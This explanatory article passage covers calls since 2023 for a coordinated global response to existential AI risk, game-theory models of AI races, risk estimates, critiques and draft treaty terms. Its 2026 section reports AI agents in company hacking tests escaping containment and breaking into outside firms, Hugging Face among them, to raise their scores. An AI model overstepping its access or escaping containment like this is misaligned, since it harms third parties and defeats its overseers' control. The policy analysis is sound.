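# Calls for a global response to existential risk from AI, and company self-regulation when governments do not act

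## The two-part proposal and where it came from

Many researchers who build artificial intelligence believe it could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Since 2023, some of them, along with public officials and the heads of leading AI companies, have called on governments to respond to this risk together. Some also argue that if governments act late or refuse to act, the companies should set their own limits and enforce them.

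The proposal makes two claims. The first is that AI might destroy humanity's future and that governments should respond together. The second is that companies should regulate themselves if governments do not act. A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone who takes the danger seriously may still doubt that companies can police themselves, and someone who thinks talk of extinction is overblown may still want companies to stop their software from breaking into other people's computers.

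### The terms

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, drafting contracts and answering medical questions. The frontier moves quickly, and GPT-4, the OpenAI model at the centre of the argument in early 2023, is now far behind it. Most of the companies in this history are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google with its laboratory Google DeepMind, Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Chinese companies also build strong models, which complicates nearly every plan to slow AI development.

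An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A cyberattack that closed hospitals across a continent would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one, because people would rebuild. If AI systems took permanent control of the world, that would be existential even if everybody survived. Public statements about AI often mention catastrophic and existential harms together.

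Rules for an industry can come from the industry, the state or a mix of the two. Under self-regulation, companies write, monitor and enforce their own rules with no legal duty to do so. For example, the American film industry rates films and cinemas agree to check ages at the door, though no federal law requires them to turn an unaccompanied fifteen-year-old away from an R-rated film. Under co-regulation, an industry body does the daily work, backed by a law and a public agency. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority, funded by a levy on advertising, rules on complaints about television adverts, and Ofcom, the state's communications regulator, can punish a broadcaster that ignores the rulings. Under binding law, such as a speed limit, people who break a rule face a penalty whether or not they agree with it.

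Oversight of frontier AI in the United States is mostly voluntary. A few states have passed safety laws, but Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reported in September 2026 that the country had no mandatory national framework, only a voluntary review that can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to new models.

### The calls of 2023 and 2025

The public campaign took off in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted the laboratories to use it to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. If the companies could not arrange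 the pause quickly, they wrote, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The proposal now under discussion reverses that order, with companies regulating themselves if governments do not act.

Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, which eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. The companies carried on, so there was no pause to verify. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute co-founder who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

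That May, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out their own scheme in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as AI far more capable than a system that matches people in every area. They thought the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance and restrict deployment. Projects below that level would be exempt.

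"As a first step, companies could voluntarily agree to begin implementing elements" of what the agency might one day require, the three men wrote, and individual countries could follow as a second step. OpenAI was therefore proposing voluntary action as a first step towards an agency, but the post did not commit any company to act and had no plan for the case in which governments never do their part. It also suggested that the leading developers might collectively agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. This is close to what the industry began to call "pacing" in 2026, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

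The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* eight days after OpenAI's post. It is the shortest of these texts and probably the best known, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short because they wanted many people to sign it and thought experts found the most severe risks hard to raise in public. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world; Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders did not sign.

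The sentence was so broad that it committed nobody to anything, and a reader cannot tell from it who should act or how. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, was somewhat more specific in the press release, where he argued that reducing the risk "will require global action" and that both industry and governments had to confront it.

By 2025 campaigners were making more specific demands and addressing them to governments. In September, the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) accompanied the launch of a new appeal during the UN General Assembly. A red line is something no AI system may do and no developer may allow, whatever the benefit. The signatories wanted governments to agree on such limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They said the agreement should build on companies' voluntary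 commitments and enforce them, so that all advanced developers would be held to the same thresholds.

A month later the Future of Life Institute released a second statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), so did four other Nobel laureates, about half a dozen former members of the US Congress, three members of the European Parliament, Prince Harry, and two people then working at OpenAI and Anthropic. The number of signatories later passed 134,000. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set no end date and gave companies no initial role.

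### What changed in 2026

Nearly all of this rested on what future systems might do until 2026, when the companies began to report what their existing systems were doing. On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic was also the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing.

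That summer's incidents reached a far wider audience. They involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers with little or no supervision. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies to get a better score. One was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had got into the systems of three organisations during similar tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). By the end of September Google and Meta had also confirmed containment failures, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a digest of the month's events by the law firm Fladgate.

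Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but people were alarmed that the agents had attacked real targets that no one had told them to attack, and that OpenAI was slow to find out. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

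On 28 July, one week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement did not yet ask for a slowdown, and it did not use the word "extinction". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 by September.

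The senior signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend.) OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, so the push did not come only from rank-and-file employees. Support was uneven, and Musk's company was notably absent. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, relayed a rough count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

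It is hard to say how much of this the Hugging Face breach caused. The statement came soon after the breach, but Anthropic had been raising the subject since June. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that what moved many signatories was probably "a general sense of uneasiness" that had several sources.

The July statement had asked a government to act because companies could not slow down by themselves. Over the next six weeks more people began to say that the companies should act anyway. Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. On 4 September, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the frontier laboratories to work together. They described coordinated pacing as "likely the only mechanisms capable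 of preventing such a catastrophe". Two days later Pachocki wrote that he favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules for all AI companies.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said OpenAI's staff had failed to absorb what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would be as careful. He called for coordination between the laboratories and raised the possibility of "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers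 of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon feared what competitive pressure would do later, and was not exposing a particular act of misconduct. He had been at Anthropic for four months and, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. He had also left before any of his shares vested, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to promote the company's stock.

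Colleagues who were staying supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", estimated the chance of this at above 10 per cent within a decade, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026) collected both replies in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. They are good evidence of what people inside the company believe, but they don't settle whether the belief is correct.

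On Saturday 12 September, four days after the resignation, the heads of the laboratories made public statements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models available. He now believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements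 with authoritarian ones, especially China.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies. Musk posted "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed early that afternoon. *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (NDTV, 2026) quotes his promise that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, wrote in the evening that the direction was correct and the details needed "working through". Amodei and Altman each committed to one concrete measure, while Musk and Hassabis only endorsed the essay.

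Other executives publicly disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that laboratories already had strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the warnings of existential risk unscientific and opposed new regulation, though he thought a laboratory that could not contain its experiments should shut down.

By mid-September, both halves of the proposal were in circulation, though seldom as "governments first, companies if they fail". Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, appealed to states and companies together in remarks quoted by Common Dreams. Amodei put a company's own step first and did not set a strict order for the rest. Altman came nearest to the conditional version. He welcomed a federal framework but, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation,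 or for an exemption from competition law, before addressing safety. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who opposed slowing down, made the bluntest demand that the companies go first. Late that Saturday night, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing had been "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by big companies to get rules written in their own favour.

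## Why the risk is said to need joint action

David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and makes the world only slightly safer. That answer is stronger or weaker depending on who would suffer in an AI disaster, who profits from fast development, and what each developer expects the others to do.

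### Who gains and who pays

National borders offer little protection against software. An AI agent running in a Californian data centre can break into a computer in Nairobi, and an AI system that had escaped its developers' control might copy itself to machines in dozens of countries. A country with strict rules therefore remains exposed to the most careless developer abroad. If it spends money on reducing the danger, other countries get the benefit without paying. Economists call such a benefit a public good. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, warned in a 2017 report that individual nations tend to underinvest in preventing global disasters for this reason.

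Companies face a similar imbalance. A developer that releases a stronger model six months before its rivals keeps the extra customers and investment, but if the model causes a disaster, most of the loss falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, a harm that a business does to people outside its dealings, such as smoke from a factory chimney.

OpenAI's breach in July 2026 was a small example. Sacks argued that legal liability already makes such behaviour expensive, and two chief executives added that customers abandon agents that misbehave. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express in September 2026, replied that the agents had attacked outsiders, so customers' choices did not make the company pay for the damage. Sinha considered liability the right tool but pointed out that it works only after harm is done. It also needs a court, a claimant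 and a solvent defendant, and an existential disaster might leave none of them.

Competition makes the imbalance worse. The Financial Express, an Indian business daily, wrote that same month that OpenAI could lose its lead if it spent another six months testing a model while Anthropic or Google carried on at full speed. The heads of the companies describe their position in much the same way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asking Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

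So developers may race even though they would all prefer a slower pace. Whether they race depends heavily on how much they stand to lose, and a small invented example can quantify this.

### A race between two developers

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race. If there is no catastrophe, each earns 50 when both make the same choice, since neither pulls ahead. If only one races, it earns 100 and the other earns 10. The probability of catastrophe is 2 per cent if both pace, 10 per cent if one races and 12 per cent if both race. If a catastrophe happens, neither developer earns anything and each loses an amount L.

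A developer's expected result is its earnings multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus L multiplied by the chance of suffering one. If both pace, that comes to 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × L, or 49 − 0.02L. These are A's results in all four cases, and B's mirror them:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 49 − 0.02L | 9 − 0.10L |
| **A races** | 90 − 0.10L | 44 − 0.12L |

If A expects B to pace, racing earns A an extra 41 (90 minus 49) but adds 8 percentage points to the chance of losing L. Racing is then worthwhile if 0.08L is less than 41, so L must be below 512.5. If A expects B to race, racing earns A an extra 35 (44 minus 9) and adds only 2 percentage points of risk, because B has already created most of the danger. Racing is then worthwhile if L is below 1,750.

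When L is below 512.5, racing is the best choice whatever the other developer does. With L at 100, each developer gets 47 if both pace and 32 if both race, but either could get 80 by racing while the other paces. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each choose sensibly end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Trust does not solve it, because A would race even if it knew for certain that B was pacing. Somebody therefore has to lower the payoff from racing. At this value of L, a penalty of more than 33 on any developer that races is enough to make pacing the better choice whatever the other does.

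When L is between 512.5 and 1,750, each developer wants to do whatever the other does. With L at 1,000, A gets 29 by pacing alongside B and −10 by racing ahead, so it has no reason to cheat. But if B races, A gets −91 by pacing and −76 by racing, so it races too. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With L at 1,000, A should pace if it thinks there is at least a 28 per cent chance that B will. At 600, where the loss is smaller, it needs to be at least 77 per cent sure. Verification, meaning ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement, can provide this confidence, and no penalty is needed as long as each developer can see the other pacing.

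When L is above 1,750, pacing is a developer's best choice whatever its rival does, so no agreement is necessary. At an L of 2,000, for example, a developer whose rival is racing gets −191 by pacing and −196 by racing.

L is the loss that the developer counts, and a company cannot lose more money than it owns, so even the prospect of extinction does not necessarily put real companies in this last group. If the owners' stake is worth 400, a catastrophe costs them 400 whether it destroys one company or kills everybody, and 400 is below 512.5. The people in charge may count more than money, since they and their families would be among the victims, and some of those who signed the July statement evidently do. A state also counts more losses than a company does, because it answers for its whole population, and this is one reason to want governments involved.

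### What the published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest formal model of an AI race, which is still useful because it shows what happens with more than two competitors. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the project has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Enmity measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

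Armstrong and colleagues then calculated how much safety each team would choose if each responded as well as it could to the others. The table below applies their formulas to one case, where the gap between the least and most capable possible teams is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
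|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams in the race usually mean more danger. A team that cuts its precautions suffers for it only if it wins, and in a crowded race it probably won't win, so it has less reason to be careful. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal to winning. In that case only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

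More information also increases the danger in this model, which surprised its creators. When every team can see the others' positions, the leading team takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. With enmity at 1, a team ahead by 0.3 sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot react to one another, whereas real companies can, so this result does not necessarily count against the transparency that advocates of pacing want. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger appears when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, and grows with the gap. Much as in the invented game, the firms race when risk is low and pace when it is high, and in between either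 racing or pacing can sustain itself. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

This matters for one version of the slowdown discussed in September 2026. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this would lengthen the gap between what a firm has and what its rivals can see. Withholding a model also does not make it harmless, since the OpenAI agents did their damage during an internal test.

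Better monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that cannot start again once they stop, each unsure whether its rival is a reckless type that will never stop. When trust is low, both firms continue until disaster strikes, but when it is high, two sensible firms almost always stop. At moderate levels of trust either can happen, and a modest improvement in monitoring can backfire because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Monitoring has to become quite fast before it helps again.

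The most direct treatment of a government ban is a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the institute, which campaigns for exactly such a ban. The model has four parameters:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard;
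- the winner's advantage, from 0 (coming second costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of losing control of the system, where 1 equals the value of winning safely;
- technological uncertainty, which blunts the effect of a lead on the chance of winning.

In a model of an AI race between two states, a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none. Four outcomes are possible. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause because the danger outweighs any prize. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it.

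By the preprint's formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (0.1 on its scale) both race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Both pause if they think it would be more than about 8.9 times that value, and between these boundaries each copies the other. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the boundaries to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to bring victory. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

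Unequal states behave differently. If uncertainty is again low and the frontrunner would win nine times in ten when both make the same choice, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does once the cost passes about 1, but the laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.7. A wider lead makes the laggard less willing to stop. Sinha used this result to argue against Amodei's plan to slow the race while using chip controls to widen the American lead over China.

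Roussel and colleagues show that a ban can serve a state's own interests. Whether it would today depends on a cost that nobody has measured, and on the simplifying assumption that pausing is completely safe. They acknowledge other simplifications. Their model has only two states, each of which chooses once and acts as a single rational decision-maker, with no elections or lobbying. They expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain, as in the 2013 model.

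They also argue that states increasingly see the danger as serious. They cite the open letters of 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and a burst of government activity, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much harsher conclusion, that racing is the only rational strategy even under existential risk. It describes a "cancellation effect", in which a catastrophe that both sides share drops out of each side's calculation. A small change to the invented game reproduces the effect. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent whether one developer races or both do. A developer facing a racing rival then expects to lose 0.12L whatever it does,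 so the size of L doesn't affect its choice, and it races even if L stands for extinction. The two could still pace together if L were large and each trusted the other, but neither could achieve this alone.

In such a race, a frightened company or country has good reason to stop by itself if doing so would greatly reduce the total danger. But if other developers would do the same work a few months later, it has very little reason to stop, however frightened it is. This is probably the strongest argument for joint action, and it is also why calls for unilateral restraint so often fail to persuade.

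Leonard Dung, one of the KU Leuven co-authors, had earlier written *Against racing to AGI* (2025) with Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They accept that advocates of racing picture a prisoner's dilemma, but argue that these advocates overestimate the value of winning and forget that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which creates part of the threat that racing is supposed to answer.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

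All of these models need a probability as an input, and the available estimates come from people's judgement. The largest source is a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 14.4 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers.

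Individual estimates vary far more. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent after allowing for other people's opinions, and above 50 per cent on his own view alone. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio put it at 20 per cent, based partly on an even chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Amodei said in September 2025 there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, put the risk at 50 per cent if anybody builds superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said the risk is less than 0.01 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has said it is more than 95 per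 cent.

These numbers are weak evidence about the size of the risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so there are no past cases to count. The forecasters are also answering different questions. Some mean extinction and others any very bad outcome, some look ahead ten years and others a century, and Irving's figure assumes that superintelligence arrives while the survey's does not. Many forecasters build AI for a living, which gives them knowledge that outsiders lack but might bias them towards reassurance or towards making their product sound powerful.

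Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on how developers and governments behave, so building it is not like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster. A forecast of a 20 per cent chance of disaster therefore includes a guess about whether the world will respond well, even though the forecast is meant to influence that response.

Numbers like these can also seem more authoritative as people repeat them. For example, Sinha described the 15 per cent in the KU Leuven model as a survey median, but Roussel and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose it as a reasonable value after looking at several surveys. In one, between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale, and in an older one, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. The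 median for extinction was around 5 per cent.

The estimates do establish that a large share of the people who know the technology best do not regard the danger as negligible. That may be enough for policy, because people take precautions against risks much smaller than 5 per cent when the loss would be severe. Sinha likened this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward justifies believing in God however unlikely God may be. Sinha objected that a large enough loss can justify any pause, and that the people asserting the loss are those who want the pause. The objection would be decisive if the probability were one in a billion. It has less force against estimates of 5 or 10 per cent, though it is a good reason to ask where those estimates come from.

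### Doubts about the premise, and about the cure

Some researchers who take AI very seriously think that people who make the existential argument are wrong about where the danger lies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast society is transformed. A new drug still needs clinical trials, however quickly an AI system designs it. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the broader view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and criticised the habit of treating it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species.

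They are also sceptical that recursive self-improvement will produce explosive growth. They think AI does far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, and that research is largely open-ended. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they put more weight on resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, than on slowing frontier AI development. They concede that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time".

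One reply is that bottlenecks hold back people who follow the rules. A hospital waits for a regulator's approval before it uses a new drug, but OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers without waiting for anyone's approval. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, which is the kind of resilience Kapoor and colleagues want more of. The dispute over self-improvement is harder to settle. Amodei believes AI's contribution to building its successors has sped up progress drastically since the summer of 2026. A system could do that by writing code and running experiments, even if it couldn't produce a publishable paper.

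The case for joint action also does not depend entirely on the risk of extinction. An AI-driven attack on the banks of twenty countries would cross borders and mainly harm people outside the company that built the AI, and competition would discourage any single company from paying to prevent it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero could still accept the whole argument of the two-developer game. They would find it harder to accept a long or worldwide halt, because only a very large potential loss would justify giving up so many benefits.

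Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in June 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". But he argued in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* that if the probability of doom really were high, all of humanity would at some point unite to prevent it, so the risk has a "self-modulating aspect". PPC Land (2025), a marketing trade publication, offered as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

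The events of 2026 give Pichai some support, since executives who had been competing hard endorsed a slower pace within weeks of the first serious incidents. But his argument depends on warnings coming early enough and on people who share a fear managing to act on it together. In the two-developer game, both sides always prefer pacing together to racing together, yet for a wide range of losses they can still race. The Montreal Protocol also needed more than shared alarm. It restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which made it costly not to join. And if people take Pichai's argument as reassurance and relax because they expect humanity to respond, that response becomes less likely.

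The last objection is that global control might do more harm than the risk it is meant to reduce. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market think tank R Street, Thierer (2023) called control by a global regulator both unwise and unlikely to work. He thought most countries would refuse a pause while their adversaries continued. He argued that serious enforcement might require mass surveillance of research, and cited Yudkowsky's suggestion that governments consider airstrikes on data centres as an example of where such thinking leads. A global regime might also block technologies that reduce other threats to humanity. Thierer also warned of "threat inflation", in which campaigners create more concern than a disinterested analysis would support.

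He is right that an authority able to inspect every large data centre and stop any project would hold enormous power that somebody might abuse. That is a good argument for keeping an agreement narrow, with limited inspections and few prohibitions, but a weaker one against having any agreement, because many of the current proposals involve a handful of companies or states and no world regulator. His prediction that countries will refuse to stop while their rivals continue also holds in the race models when there is no verification and no penalty. An agreement would supply both.

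Thierer would rely instead on informal norms and constant communication between governments, developers and professional bodies. In the two-developer game, this could be enough if each developer wants to match the other and the only obstacle is doubt about the other's intentions. It would achieve little if a developer gains by racing even when it knows its rival is pacing.

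## What an international agreement would have to contain

Thierer's informal norms would leave each developer free to cheat whenever it would benefit. To remove that temptation, an agreement has to specify which activities it covers, what the parties must do or stop doing, how they check each other's compliance, and what happens to a party that breaks the rules.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains an unusually complete draft treaty. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would stop AI capabilities from advancing until developers could build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues think this might take decades, and they concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. The draft is extreme,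 but it deals with all four matters, so it is useful for comparison with milder proposals.

### What it covers

Nobody knows how to measure how close a developer is to superintelligence. The institute's draft therefore regulates what a developer needs to get there: computing power, specialised chips and research into better methods. Leaving one out would weaken the limits on the others. If a treaty capped computing power but ignored research, for example, developers would find more efficient methods and build stronger models under the cap.

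*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a scheme with a much narrower scope. It applies only to the largest training runs, which Belfield expected to cost billions of dollars, so it covers five to ten companies.

A red line applies to what a system does, whatever its size. A small model that helped someone design a virus would cross it, even though a limit on computing power would allow the model. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when someone could already steal it. Belfield gives this as the reason governments turned to compute thresholds, which are rules for models trained with more than a set number of computing operations.

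The agreement would also have to cover models that a company has not released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a treaty limited to released products would not have applied to them. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan by the AI forecasters at AI Futures Project, is a temporary legal pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of internal models.

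Amodei would begin with a much smaller deal and add to it. The Indian Express summarised his ideas for coordination with China, which rise through four levels:

- a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons;
- compulsory tests of powerful models for cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks before release;
- an agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement;
- a full pause.

The first two levels mainly concern products. Once a Chinese company releases a model, American testers can ask it for help with a pathogen. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, the testers can examine it thoroughly on their own computers. Neither country has to let inspectors in. The third and fourth levels concern work inside a laboratory, which outsiders cannot see. Amodei thought a full pause was unlikely because it would be so hard to verify. In November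 2026 he called a pause undesirable, arguing that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

Even the ban on AI-assisted bioweapons could be broken in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which signed it, secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards. Tests of public models would not reveal a version that an army kept for itself. The tests would do more to stop terrorists, whom both governments have reason to fear.

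### What it forbids or requires

The institute's draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (single additions or multiplications). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would ban training runs of a size that companies have already completed. People could still use existing models.

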